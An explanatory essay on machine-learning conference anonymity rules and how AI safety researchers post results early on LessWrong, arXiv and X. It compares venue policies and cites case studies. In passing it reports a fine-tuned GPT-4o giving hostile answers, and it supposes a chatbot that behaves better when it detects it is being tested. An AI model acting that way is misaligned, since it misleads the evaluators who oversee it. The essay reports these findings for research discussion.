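# Conference anonymity rules and the early posting of AI safety results on LessWrong, arXiv and X

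## Blind review and the present rule: authors may post but should not promote

In double-blind peer review, reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and authors do not know who is reviewing it. The large machine-learning conferences use it, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and AISTATS (the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics). In machine learning, a conference paper counts as a full publication, much as a journal article does in other fields.

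Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, submit to the same conferences, but many first publish the work under their own names. They may write about it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the field's research appears. They may also upload a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, to arXiv, or summarise the result on X. A reviewer who has seen any of these knows whose paper it is.

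The main conferences now let authors post their papers but, to varying degrees, restrict promotion, meaning efforts to draw attention to a paper under review. Until 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) banned, for a period around review, preprints that named their authors. Authors may now post and discuss such preprints at any time, according to ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system. The new Alignment Journal requires a public preprint.

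### What blind review protects

ICML says blind review is meant to "reduce biases that might arise from having knowledge of a submission's authors". A reviewer might trust an experiment more because it comes from a famous laboratory, or forgive a gap in a friend's proof. Acceptances matter because universities and funders use them to award jobs, tenure and grants. The program chairs, the researchers who run ICLR, made that point when explaining their 2027 submission policies. They also said that reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether it matters, and called the second judgement entirely subjective. A well-known name presumably influences that judgement most.

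Anonymity also shields reviewers from authors. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a fault in OpenReview, the website these conferences use for submissions and reviews. Without needing any preprints, the attackers took the names of authors and reviewers for more than ten thousand papers, 45% of the conference. ICLR found that outsiders were harassing reviewers and offering them bribes, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) explained that it had restored every score to its value before the authors' replies and given each paper a new area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviewers.

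### From deadline to decision

Authors first register a title, an abstract and a full list of names in OpenReview, which hides the names from reviewers. They submit the anonymous paper about a week later. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and the organisers assign each paper to reviewers who have no conflict of interest, such as a shared employer or a recent joint paper. ICML aims for three reviews of each paper. The authors then answer the reviews, the reviewers discuss the paper with them and with each other, and the area chair recommends a decision. The organisers can desk-reject a paper that breaks the rules, which means turning it away without weighing its merits.

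The ICLR 2027 call for papers set the paper deadline at 25 September 2026, the release of reviews at 5 November and decisions at 16 December. A post that names a paper's authors can reach a reviewer at any time in those nearly twelve weeks. The period is often longer because most papers are rejected at the first attempt. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its 19,525 valid submissions, and many of the rest have probably gone on to another conference and another round of anonymous review.

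Conferences differ on whether to name authors after review. ICLR names them for every paper once decisions are made, including rejected papers. If authors withdraw a paper after the submission deadline, ICLR names them immediately and keeps the paper public. The chairs argue that people who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to stand behind it whatever the outcome. If a paper is rejected at NeurIPS or ICML, its authors can choose whether to be named.

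### How a post gives the authors away

The simplest way for a reviewer to identify a paper's authors is to search for its title, which will usually bring up the arXiv version, with the names at the top, if there is one. Changing the title helps only a little if the paper coins a name for a behaviour or a method, as safety papers often do, because a search for an unusual phrase can lead straight to the forum post that introduced it. Reviewers can also find the preprint without trying to identify anyone. ICML acknowledges that an ordinary literature search can turn it up, and asks reviewers to read the paper at least once before they start one.

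Code can also reveal who wrote a paper. A link to a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software, normally contains the owner's username, and ICML warns that such a link in a submission may lead to desk rejection. A thread on X differs from all of these because reviewers don't have to search for it. It appears in their feed with the authors' names and perhaps praise from people they respect.

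The conferences hold authors responsible for clues to their identity inside the submission, and authors can have their paper rejected over a stray username or an acknowledgement. They mostly don't blame authors for clues outside it. ICML tells authors that they do not breach its policy if outside material could let reviewers infer their identities, and it requires reviewers not to look for such material.

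### The rules now in force

The NeurIPS 2026 main-track handbook contains the fullest statement of this rule. A preprint that names its authors does not lead to rejection, whether it is on arXiv, another repository, a personal website or social media. The public version may not carry the label "Under review at NeurIPS" or similar wording. Authors may submit an anonymous version of work they have already posted without citing the post. Reviewers must not try to discover who the authors are, and NeurIPS gives searching arXiv as an example of a violation. A reviewer who finds the preprint by accident has no conflict of interest and may continue reviewing. However, "aggressive advertising of papers under submission may be deemed a violation" of the double-blind policy, for which the stated penalty is desk rejection.

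ICML has a different rule. Its 2026 call for papers allows authors to post on preprint servers and give talks about the work during review. But they must "under no circumstances" advertise it as an ICML submission between submission and the decision, and the call mentions talks and social media as places where this might happen. An author may therefore write a long thread about the result, provided the thread does not reveal where the paper is under review. The submission itself must not refer to the named version. ICML's chairs investigate suspected breaches and may reject the paper. They also keep a list of offenders, which they may share with other conferences and journals that ask for it. These terms are for 2026; *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, has since announced the next call, with a deadline of 22 January.

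ICLR's 2027 author guidelines are the most relaxed of the four. Authors may put a paper on arXiv before or during review, and a nearly identical version there does not violate anonymity as long as the submission does not explicitly refer to it. Authors should cite their other related papers in the third person. The guidelines do not mention social media or advertising. In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR recommended that reviewers who see the arXiv version ignore it.

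AISTATS is the strictest about publicity. In its answers to authors for 2026, it permits arXiv but tells authors not to cite the arXiv paper, and it "strongly" discourages them from advertising the preprint on social media or in the press. The guidance on advertising is only advice, but AISTATS also has a firm rule, similar to ICML's, that nobody may identify the work as an AISTATS submission from the submission of the abstract until the decision.

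### Why allow posting at all

NeurIPS says its rule is meant to give authors "the date-stamp of a public preprint" and let them share work promptly, while protecting the integrity of the review.

The posting date matters because two groups often reach the same result within weeks of each other, and a dated public version shows who had what, and when, before a committee has accepted the paper. NeurIPS 2026 also used dates in its review process, treating arXiv and published papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous with its submissions. This means that reviewers should not reject a submission for resembling one of those papers. A team could therefore expect later authors to treat its result as prior work if it posted in February, but not if it waited until its paper was accepted.

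An author who waited for acceptance before posting would wait about three months at best and, with an acceptance rate near 27%, quite possibly through two or three conferences. During that time, other researchers would work without the result or repeat it.

The best argument for restricting promotion but not posting is that promotion puts more pressure on blind review. A reviewer who follows instructions may well never see an unpromoted paper among the many on arXiv, but a popular thread reaches even reviewers who follow instructions. If a conference must restrict something, it makes sense to restrict promotion, which exposes the most reviewers. This also does the least harm to science, since anyone who needs the paper can still get it without the thread. I think this argument is sound as far as it goes.

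The rule depends on authors being able to post without promoting, but the two are harder to separate on a forum. A LessWrong post is a dated document that also appears on a front page, collects votes and comments, and reaches the site's regular readers, some of whom review safety papers.

### Vague words and scarce enforcement

NeurIPS does not define "aggressive". One post on X from the first author is surely acceptable, since NeurIPS lists social media among the places where a preprint may appear, and a paid campaign is surely unacceptable. The rule is unclear for ordinary cases between these, such as a twelve-part thread with figures, a repost of that thread by a laboratory's official account, or a podcast interview in the week when reviewers are writing. NeurIPS also does not specify whose advertising counts, so an author cannot tell whether an employer's press office could put the paper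 at risk.

The computer-vision conference CVPR tried a clearer and harsher rule. In the 2022 *REVIEWER GUIDELINES*, the organisers accepted arXiv preprints and told reviewers who knew or suspected the authors' identity that they could usually continue if they felt able to be impartial. But CVPR barred authors from posting about their submissions on social media. In June 2023 twenty-two researchers proposed repealing the ban, in a motion recorded in the meeting notes of PAMI-TC, the committee whose votes set CVPR's policies. They conceded that the ban was well intended but argued that "fair enforcement is not possible". Authors had to keep silent, while colleagues at the same institution and influential people outside the field could still share the paper. The proposers concluded that only well-known authors got publicity under the ban.

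Attendees passed the repeal by 626 votes to 418, according to CVF's *CVPR 2023 Voting Results* (2023). The proposers offered no measurements, so the vote is evidence of what researchers had experienced, or thought they had. Four in ten voters preferred to keep the ban. From CVPR 2024, authors could post about their papers if they left out the name of the conference. This is almost exactly ICML's rule, and its practical advantage is that anyone can check whether a post contains the word "ICML" without having to judge whether a thread is aggressive.

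The ban on reviewers searching for the papers they review is even harder to enforce. ICML admits that it cannot "explicitly enforce" its ban, since the organisers cannot see searches made on a reviewer's own computer. In anonymous surveys, more than a third of reviewers have admitted to looking for a paper they were reviewing.

There appears to be no public record of any of these conferences rejecting a paper for promotion, though they may well issue private warnings. ICLR reported 779 desk rejections in 2026 and attributed part of the unusually high number to invented references. It did not mention publicity, but it did not publish a full breakdown either, so the total could include a few such cases. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lists breaches of author anonymity, but not advertising, among the grounds for desk rejection, although the list is open-ended and any breach of the call for papers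 can qualify. Organisers do reject papers in large numbers when they can detect an offence. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML had desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers among their authors had broken the rules on using language models.

### Three posts before one deadline

Suppose a safety team finishes a result on 1 September 2026 and wants to publish a LessWrong post, an arXiv paper and an X thread before submitting to ICLR 2027. The call for papers lists deadlines of 18 September for abstracts and 25 September for papers, so the team has a little over three weeks. An early version of the author guidelines listed the paper deadline as 16 September.

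Posting a paper on arXiv is the simplest case because ICLR explicitly allows it before or after the deadline, even if the paper is nearly identical to the submission.

The LessWrong post is almost certainly fine too. ICLR's ban on submitting work already published elsewhere exempts papers that have appeared on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)", and a forum fits that description. On anonymity, the answer about nearly identical versions mentions only arXiv, so the team is relying on a close analogy between arXiv and LessWrong.

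ICLR offers no guidance on the X thread, and the natural reading is that the thread is allowed. A careful team would still leave ICLR's name out of the thread and the post, since ICML and AISTATS both prohibit naming the conference and the team loses nothing by omitting it. ICML's 2026 rules would also allow the thread if it didn't name the conference. At NeurIPS, whether it is acceptable would depend on what "aggressive" means, and AISTATS would discourage it.

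The submission must then read as though the three posts did not exist. It cannot contain "we first described this result on LessWrong", or link to the discussion to thank the forum's commenters. If the post links to code on the team's GitHub account, the submission needs an anonymous copy of the code, in a compressed file or a separate repository. The team may keep the name it coined for its method, even though a search for it would find the post. The team may also give the submission a different title, which ICLR lets authors edit until the paper deadline.

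An older post needs different handling. If the team published a preliminary finding in July and built the new paper on it, the submission should cite the July post in the third person ("Smith and Lee found", never "we found"). It is harder to know what to do if the July post already contained half of the new results. ICLR tells authors to cite related work but not to mention a near-duplicate, and it does not explain how to tell the two apart. Asking the program chairs before the deadline would be the safest way to settle it.

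Some exposure is beyond the team's control. ICLR publishes reviews while the process is still running, and anyone logged in to OpenReview can comment publicly on a paper during the discussion from 5 to 18 November. A helpful reader could link to the LessWrong post, and the reviewers would see it. If ICLR rejects the paper on 16 December, it will attach the authors' names to the rejected version. The team will then have five weeks to prepare the paper for ICML's deadline, and the September posts will still be online.

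## The case for a ban on posting: ACL's anonymity period, 2018 to 2024

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on natural language processing. Until 2018, these conferences had no common policy on preprints. Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) report in *The Double Bind* that some calls for papers asked authors not to post their submissions, while others, including the call for ACL's 2016 conference, explicitly allowed it. ACL then adopted one rule for its main conferences and its journal, and kept it for six years.

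### The rule

The anonymity period ran from one month before the submission deadline until the organisers accepted or rejected the paper or the authors withdrew it. During that time, ACL barred authors from posting a version of the paper online under their names, on penalty of rejection. A "version" was any paper with essentially the same scientific content, even if it had a different title or structure, and an abstract counted as a version of the paper it summarised. The rule covered unrefereed papers posted anywhere online, including arXiv, so a LessWrong post setting out the same result would very probably have broken it.

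Authors could still post an anonymous preprint at any time, although few platforms offered that. They could also post under their own names before the period began and then submit an anonymous version. In that case they had to tell the program chairs about the preprint, and they could not cite or update it until the decision. ACL also asked them not to advertise it. The ban on updates, which exempted corrections to people's names, was meant to stop what ACL called "flag planting", in which authors post a placeholder just before the period starts and fill in the real paper later.

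### ICLR's calendar under ACL's rule

ICLR never had such a rule, but its 2027 calendar illustrates how long a ban on posting could last. With a paper deadline of 25 September 2026, the ban would have run from 25 August until decisions on 16 December, which is 113 days.

The safety team that finished its result on 1 September would have been a week too late to post it, and its arXiv paper, LessWrong post and X thread would all have had to wait until the middle of December. If ICLR then rejected the paper and the team wanted to try ICML, whose deadline is 22 January, a second period would have begun on 22 December. The team would have had six days to publish before it had to wait again, this time for ICML's decision. A team that finished on 20 August could have posted immediately, but it could not have corrected a mistake in the preprint for almost four months.

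### Why ACL's members wanted protection

ACL surveyed its community in June 2017, before it wrote the rule. Foster, Hearst and colleagues (2017), in *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing*, counted 623 complete responses, equal to about a fifth of the membership. Double-blind review mattered to 88% of respondents. It mattered more than being able to post preprints to 65%, while only 9% ranked posting higher. From a list of possible reviewing models, 240 people chose a ban on preprints before acceptance, and 147 of them chose only that option. The survey showed strong support for protecting blind review, but only a minority favoured a complete ban, and ACL adopted a milder rule.

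Respondents gave the most weight to unconscious bias against authors from underrepresented groups. They also said they did not want their own reputation, or lack of one, to affect how reviewers treated them. An author at an obscure university may get a fair hearing only if the reviewer does not know where the paper came from, while a well-known author can expect one with or without anonymity.

This protection is much weaker if it is voluntary. An unknown author who keeps quiet still competes for a limited number of places with papers that famous authors have posted, and any favour reviewers show those papers lowers the unknown author's chance of acceptance. Authors who would rather wait then come under pressure to publicise their own work. A common rule removes that pressure because their competitors have to wait too. One academic whom Pranav and colleagues interviewed wanted slower science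 for a similar reason, "not optimizing for flag planting".

In the 2017 survey, about 51% of men and 34% of women said they uploaded preprints at least sometimes. If a visible name helps a paper, unrestricted posting would have helped men more often.

Defenders could add that a ban seemed unlikely to lose ACL many submissions. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they would probably still submit if ACL banned preprints before acceptance, and fewer than 5% said they would probably stop.

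### The month before the deadline

The most damaging objection is that the rule failed to restrain many of the authors it was meant for. A group with plenty of staff and computing power could finish a paper five weeks before the deadline, post it with its authors' names, and leave it online throughout the review. A smaller group that worked up to the deadline had to stay anonymous. A graduate student at a leading institution told Pranav and colleagues that better resources gave authors "a better chance of working around" the policy. Reviewers were therefore more likely to know who wrote a paper if it came from a rich laboratory, which is close to the opposite of what the rule's supporters wanted.

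The anonymity period also gave authors a reason to rush. In LMU Munich's *Comment 158*, one of a collection of comments on ACL's reviewing, a researcher complained that the period seemed to encourage authors to post a rough version before it began. The same researcher could revise a paper much further before posting it when submitting to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The ban on updates made this worse because authors could not replace the rough version until the decision. Foster and colleagues had found that people who posted preprints most often changed them because they had discovered an error.

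ACL could have closed the gap by starting the period earlier, but that would have lengthened the ban on posting for everybody. It could instead have refused any paper that had ever appeared under its authors' names, which would have shut out authors who had posted a paper after a rejection or had first intended it for a conference in another field.

### Junior authors and the fear of being overtaken

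Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) made the fullest published case against such bans in *ArXiving Before Submission Helps Everyone*. They argued that the visibility of the latest paper hardly matters to a professor with 200 publications, but that a beginner's first preprint is "the step from zero to one". Recruiters and seminar organisers can find a new researcher through a preprint. Under a ban, famous laboratories keep their other advantages, including people who know how to write papers that reviewers find hard to reject.

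In ACL's own survey, 56% of graduate students said they uploaded preprints at least sometimes, compared with 36% of academic researchers, and students made up two-thirds of those who always did. The ban therefore restricted one of the groups with the least established reputations the most. A student at a less prominent institution told Pranav and colleagues that the policy had reinforced "academic isolation", because researchers there rely on visibility to find collaborators.

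Mishkin and colleagues also worried about scooping, where someone else publishes the same idea first. They simulated a paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each submission. After each rejection, a rival may appear with the same idea, and the authors lose if the rival's paper is accepted first. Even without rivals, a paper would need five submissions on average, and about half of papers would still not have been accepted after three. Mishkin and colleagues concluded that a wait of "3-6 months" was more like one to three years.

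That overstates the harm done by ACL's rule. The simulation gives every paper the same odds of acceptance, but good papers presumably get in sooner. ACL never made authors wait for acceptance. A rejection ended the anonymity period, and they could post before the next one began if there was a gap between the two. ACL also told authors they didn't need to make detailed comparisons with papers that had appeared less than three months before the deadline, which reduced the damage a rival could do during a single round of review.

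Their best example concerns an activation function, a small formula that sets the output of each unit in a neural network. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed one called SiLU in an arXiv paper in June 2016, and ICLR rejected the paper. In 2017 a team at Google Brain proposed the same function under the name Swish, which became popular. The arXiv paper let Hendrycks and Gimpel show that they had proposed it first, and software libraries adopted their name for it. The episode shows that a public date can be valuable, but it is weaker evidence against a temporary ban, since the ACL rule would have let them post before the anonymity period or after the rejection.

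Mishkin and colleagues argued that bias from revealing authors' identities was too small to justify giving up preprints. They cited studies suggesting that it shifts the chance of acceptance by at most three or four percentage points, and compared this with the randomness of reviewing, which they put at around 50%. The comparison is unconvincing because random error both helps and hurts everyone, and much of it evens out over a career, whereas a bias hurts the same people each time. Even three points matter, since an author who starts with a 25% chance of acceptance and loses three points has lost about an eighth of that chance.

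### Why anonymous preprints did not settle it

Anonymous preprints look like the obvious compromise, since they would make an idea public and establish its date without naming the authors. In the 2017 survey, 55% of respondents wanted ACL to lobby preprint servers to accept them.

The problem arises when a conference rejects the paper. Its authors can stay anonymous for one or more further rounds of review, or they can put their names on the preprint before submitting again. If the next conference allows named preprints, many of its submissions will have known authors anyway. If it forbids them, rejected authors have to choose between taking credit now and trying again to publish. Mishkin and colleagues also objected that anonymous authors cannot easily share code or discuss their work with readers, and they thought compulsory anonymity nearly as harmful as a ban on posting.

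Meanwhile, the field was speeding up. The researcher in *Comment 158* had waited about half a year for a final decision on one paper. Some respondents in 2017 had warned that a ban could alienate researchers from neighbouring fields, and those researchers could submit instead to machine-learning conferences that allowed posting.

### The repeal

By 2023 an ACL working group was reconsidering the policy. Its twelve listed contacts included Iryna Gurevych, Jason Eisner and Joakim Nivre, who had co-written the report on the 2017 survey. In ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* (2023), which closed on 22 September, the group asked for views on letting authors put versions of their submissions online at any time, and on letting them mention those preprints at any time, including on social media. The group acknowledged that the two changes together amounted to cancelling the anonymity period.

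ACL accepted both changes and added a caution against too much publicity. If it had accepted only the first, its policy would have been close to that of NeurIPS, which permits posts and restricts promotion. ACL adopted the working group's recommendations on 12 January 2024, and they first applied to the 15 February submission deadline (ACL, 2024).

NAACL's *Anonymity policy changes* (2024) gave two dates from which people submitting to ACL's North American conference could post their papers. Those whose papers had gone through review in October 2023 or earlier could post from 12 January, while those in the December round had to wait until 15 February. Both groups would send their papers to the conference on 20 February.

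### What ACL put in its place

The new policy focuses on choosing reviewers rather than stopping authors from posting. Submissions remain anonymous, and authors must declare any preprint that names them when they submit. They can also have ACL Rolling Review publish an anonymous preprint, which stays anonymous after the review. ACL asks reviewers to disclose what they already know about a paper and considers their answers when it assigns and uses reviews. ACL Rolling Review gives priority to reviews by people who do not know who the authors are.

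This arrangement distinguishes between reviewers who could find out who wrote a paper and those who already have. If two reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper find a serious flaw and a third, who does, is enthusiastic, the area chair can give the third review less weight. However, the arrangement depends on reviewers being candid and on having enough qualified people who haven't seen the preprint, which may not be possible in a small field where most experts read the same forum.

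ACL gives this shortage as its reason for caution about publicity. When it announced the change, ACL explained that it wants competent reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper to recommend it before it is accepted, and that such reviewers are harder to recruit when authors share their work widely. It also planned awards for unpublicised work. For conferences in 2025, ACL told organisers in its *Best Paper Committee Chair Handbook* to look for papers already on arXiv when they checked eligibility for awards. Prizes give most authors little incentive to avoid publicity, because they do not expect to win one.

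### CVPR's ban on promotion alone

CVPR restricted publicity about submitted papers but not posting on arXiv. In 2014 its members agreed that a submission does not break the double-blind rule if a reader can identify the authors only with outside help, such as a web search. A year later they barred authors from discussing submitted papers with the media before acceptance, according to PAMI-TC's *List of Approved TC Motions*. A 2021 motion extended the restriction to social media.

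The organisers of CVPR 2022 made that motion slightly stricter. CVPR's *AUTHOR GUIDELINES* (2021) set a 134-day "social media silence period" from 19 October 2021 to 2 March 2022. It began four weeks before the original deadline to stop authors from posting just before they submitted. During this period, authors could not post about their paper on social media, even without mentioning CVPR. They could upload the paper to arXiv and give academic talks, as long as they did not mention CVPR. They could also build a project website but not share its address on social media, and a YouTube video had to be unlisted with comments turned off. The organisers could reject a paper for a violation or remove it from the proceedings.

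The organisers justified the ban by arguing that reviewers might take excitement on social media as a sign that a paper is good. Authors who have few followers, or who think it wrong to campaign, would then lose out. The organisers exempted arXiv because it gives experts early access to papers and does not itself show how much attention a paper is getting. A LessWrong post would not meet the second condition, because its vote count is public. The organisers also denied that the ban slowed science, arguing that scientific progress comes from experts rather than the general public. But experts use social media too. Mishkin and colleagues had listed Twitter accounts that announce new arXiv papers among the tools researchers use to keep up.

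The guidelines applied only to promotion that authors started themselves, and this gap led PAMI-TC members to propose the 2023 repeal. The repeal replaced only the earlier motions on social media, and CVPR still warned authors about a "media ban" in its 2026 guidelines. In an undated explanation, CVPR chairs interpreted the press embargo as barring discussion of the submitted paper but not the technology behind it. An author can therefore describe a submission to any number of followers on X, without naming the conference, but should not discuss it with a reporter.

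## The case for publishing at once: what safety researchers do and why

Many AI safety researchers publish a result as soon as it is ready and leave peer review for later, because they believe that waiting a few months would do significant harm. ACL's anonymity period made sense only if such a delay did little harm.

### Reasons not to wait

Much safety research concerns particular models that people are using now. Suppose a team discovers that a popular chatbot behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. If the team told nobody until a conference accepted the paper, the company would probably not hear of the problem for three months or more. AI companies release new models every few months, so it might have trained a replacement by then.

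The people who can act on a safety result are often outside the conference system. Engineers at the company that built the model can change how they train it, and officials can take the finding into account when they write rules. Conference acceptance matters less to them than to an academic applying for jobs, but they still depend on somebody having checked whether the result is right.

Supporters of immediate publication say that forum readers do much of the checking that peer reviewers do, and do it sooner. A post can attract detailed objections within days, and anyone can read the objections and the replies, whereas at many journals the equivalent discussion stays private. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal whose founders have many criticisms of forums, acknowledges that online distribution is "extremely rapid" and that a few papers receive deep scrutiny there.

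Researchers also post early to get credit for their ideas, though academics elsewhere may not regard a forum post as a publication. Somebody could add a little to the idea, write a paper and receive the credit for all of it. Some researchers worry about this and also put the work on arXiv, where other authors can cite it in the usual way.

Some researchers skip peer review altogether. They argue that writing for a conference takes time away from research and can push them towards questions that reviewers like. A researcher whose work fits no established field may also reach more of the right people by writing clear posts and contacting them directly. Critics within the safety community reply that most people don't work that hard at contacting outsiders, and that authors who never face academic reviewers can spend months repeating work they had not heard of. They add that a badly explained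 result mainly harms its readers, so authors tend to underestimate the harm.

Urgency is a strong reason to post tests of current models early but a weak one for theory, because a theorem about idealised agents will still be true next year. The reasons to post theory early are to get feedback and credit, and these apply about equally in any other part of computer science.

### Two papers from first post to acceptance

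In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the code's comments did not mention. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, and did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of them. The finding was urgent because OpenAI was already selling this kind of further training to customers.

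ICML's 2025 submission deadline was 30 January. Betley and colleagues put the paper on arXiv on 24 February, and a LessWrong post and a thread on X appeared at about the same time. ICML accepted the paper on 1 May. The authors' names were therefore public for 66 of the 91 days between the deadline and the decision. A reviewer who followed safety research on X would have had trouble avoiding the thread.

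ICML's 2026 rule would allow this sequence, as long as the authors did not name the conference. Under ACL's old rule, they would have had to stay silent from 30 December until 1 May. They apparently were not ready to post before the deadline, so other researchers would have lost about nine weeks to test the effect on other models.

The other paper began as a long post that Neel Nanda wrote with Tom Lieberum and published on the forum in mid-August 2022. The post was about grokking, in which a small neural network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule behind them. Nanda had worked out how one such network added numbers on a clock face. arXiv rejected the post twice, first as a simple PDF and then after Nanda had typeset it like an academic paper.

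Nanda and four co-authors developed the work into *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and submitted it to ICLR 2023, whose deadline was at the end of September. This version appeared on arXiv in January 2023, shortly before ICLR accepted it. During most of the review period, a reviewer could have found the forum post and its author by searching for "grokking". The post would even have met ACL's timetable, because it appeared about two weeks before a one-month anonymity period would have begun.

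ICLR accepted the grokking paper five months after the forum post, and ICML accepted *Emergent Misalignment* after a little over two months. Both papers were unusually successful, so they are poor guides to what happens to an ordinary safety paper. They show that a paper can still be accepted after its public version has been widely read, but not whether the authors' names helped.

### Which papers the forum checks

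A popular post may get better criticism than a conference paper, since dozens of specialists can read it and some will try to reproduce the result, but most posts are not popular. The Alignment Journal described feedback on preprints, technical reports and forum posts as "extremely uneven", and said that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Managing editors MacKinlay and Riedel, in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), added that trends and hype can direct attention to the wrong papers.

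If a post has no critical comments, readers cannot tell whether experts checked it and found nothing wrong or nobody worked through the argument. Votes do not resolve this, because people can vote for a post that is interesting or well written without checking its proofs. A conference at least assigns reviewers to papers that nobody would have chosen to read, although those reviewers may be rushed or badly matched to the paper.

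Early posting also spreads errors as quickly as good results. If a team reports that a safety method works and somebody finds a mistake a week later, the correction may reach only a fraction of the people who saw the first thread, and a company could already have adopted the method. Peer review would catch some of these mistakes but not all, and waiting for it would delay results that are correct and urgent. Researchers can reduce the risk without waiting by sending a draft to a few critics first and stating prominently what they have not yet tested.

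The case for publishing at once is stronger for some results than for others. A team that has found a serious fault in a widely used model has a good reason to publish quickly, because delay harms users. There is less reason to hurry with a claim to have made a model safe, since other people may rely on it and take more risks. People who argue for early posting don't usually distinguish between these cases.

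### From a forum post to arXiv

Safety researchers commonly advise putting substantial forum research on arXiv as well. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, then lists it, and people outside the safety community are more likely to find and cite it. Analysts who summarise evidence for governments, for example, may search only scholarly databases and so miss a result that exists only on LessWrong.

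Two teams spent roughly 100 and 150 hours turning conceptual forum posts into arXiv papers, which included adding new arguments, figures and references. A first-time author may also need an endorsement from someone who has already published there. arXiv's moderators can reject a paper without giving detailed reasons, as happened to Nanda, and a casual style or unusual format seems to make rejection more likely.

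arXiv made things harder for authors of conceptual work in October 2025. Its computer-science section announced that it would take position papers, which argue for a view, and review papers, which survey existing research, only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Acceptance at a workshop, a smaller meeting often attached to a conference, would generally not be enough. arXiv explained that its moderators were struggling with a flood of such papers, many of them easy to produce with language models.

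A safety researcher who writes an essay on why a type of AI system would be hard to control may therefore be unable to post it in arXiv's computer-science section before review. ArXiv's policy is in one respect stricter than ACL's old one, because a rejection does not free the author to post there. But the author can still publish the essay on LessWrong, or in a repository that takes philosophy or social science. If the essay contains a new theorem or a formal model, the author can also present it as a research paper, as long as that is an honest description.

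Advice on turning forum posts into papers seldom covers the best order for the post, preprint, thread and conference submission, and conference rules mostly leave the order open. Putting the preprint up first, or on the same day, lets the post and the thread link to a stable version. Betley and colleagues submitted their paper before publishing any of the three, which gave them a finished manuscript to post and kept reviewers from seeing their names for the first few weeks.

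### A journal that requires a public preprint

The Alignment Journal, unlike venues that impose embargoes, requires every submission to be public already "in non-anonymized form" on one of five preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN (originally for social science), ECCC (computational complexity), PhilPapers (philosophy) or PsyArXiv (psychology). LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are not on the list, so an author who has published only a forum post must normally upload a preprint before submitting.

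The journal requires a preprint except for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow. arXiv posts position papers only after peer review, so without this exception they would lack the preprint that the journal requires before review. Authors can explain the problem in a note to the editor. The journal still rejects position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys "without deep synthesis".

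MacKinlay and Riedel had hoped that *The Alignment Journal* would receive its first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. The journal began by inviting selected authors, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced there that anyone could submit. Its home page then listed four papers under review, with their titles and abstracts and a button for volunteering as a reviewer. The journal had found three of the nine reviewers it was looking for, and two of the papers had none yet.

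One of the four, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends an earlier theorem. Under that theorem, anyone could reconstruct an approximate model of an agent's surroundings by questioning the agent, if the agent was nearly optimal across many goals. The theorem assumed an agent that sees everything relevant and never acts at random, and the new paper drops both assumptions. The home page does not give the authors' names, but the journal's rule means a reader can normally find them by searching for the title.

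Hiding authors' names from reviewers would be pointless. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026) describes a tentative plan in which reviewers know who the authors are, but authors do not know who is reviewing them. If the journal accepts a paper, it would name the reviewers by default, although an editor could keep a name secret in unusual circumstances. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers would stay anonymous and the authors could publish the discussion.

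The plan's stated reason for this secrecy is that it lets reviewers, especially junior ones, be honest without fear of reprisal. Authors get no comparable protection from reviewers' bias. Naming reviewers after acceptance gives them a reason to be careful about papers they recommend, but it does not expose a reviewer who unfairly gets a paper rejected, a weakness acknowledged in the plan.

NeurIPS treats aggressive advertising during review as a possible offence, whereas the Alignment Journal planned to announce submissions itself on its website, X and the Alignment Forum to find reviewers. A specialist who sees an interesting title can volunteer, and the editors assess volunteers' expertise as they would anyone else's. The journal argued that this probably introduced less bias than letting authors suggest their own reviewers, as many journals do. That seems plausible, but a well-known author's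 friends and rivals may be among the first to volunteer.

The journal pays reviewers to try to correct the uneven attention that papers get on LessWrong. It proposed roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with another $100 for each week saved. On that scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. If this works, an unfashionable paper by an unknown author will get a careful reading that it would probably not get on LessWrong, though the money does not guarantee that a suitable reviewer will accept the job.

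Each accepted paper also comes with a reviewer's summary, which includes the main caveats. The organisers tried this in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on decision theory (the study of rational choice), warned that its theorems depended on strong assumptions and that readers expecting new mathematics might find the proofs disappointing. A newcomer can learn more from that warning than from a vote count. The organisers had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers over the summaries, but found very few.

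Speed is central to the journal's appeal. Its managing editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though they do not expect to be that fast at first. In the ODYSSEY trial, reviewers delivered their first reports promptly but were slow to respond afterwards. The main advantage of requiring a preprint is that people can read a result even if its review is slow.

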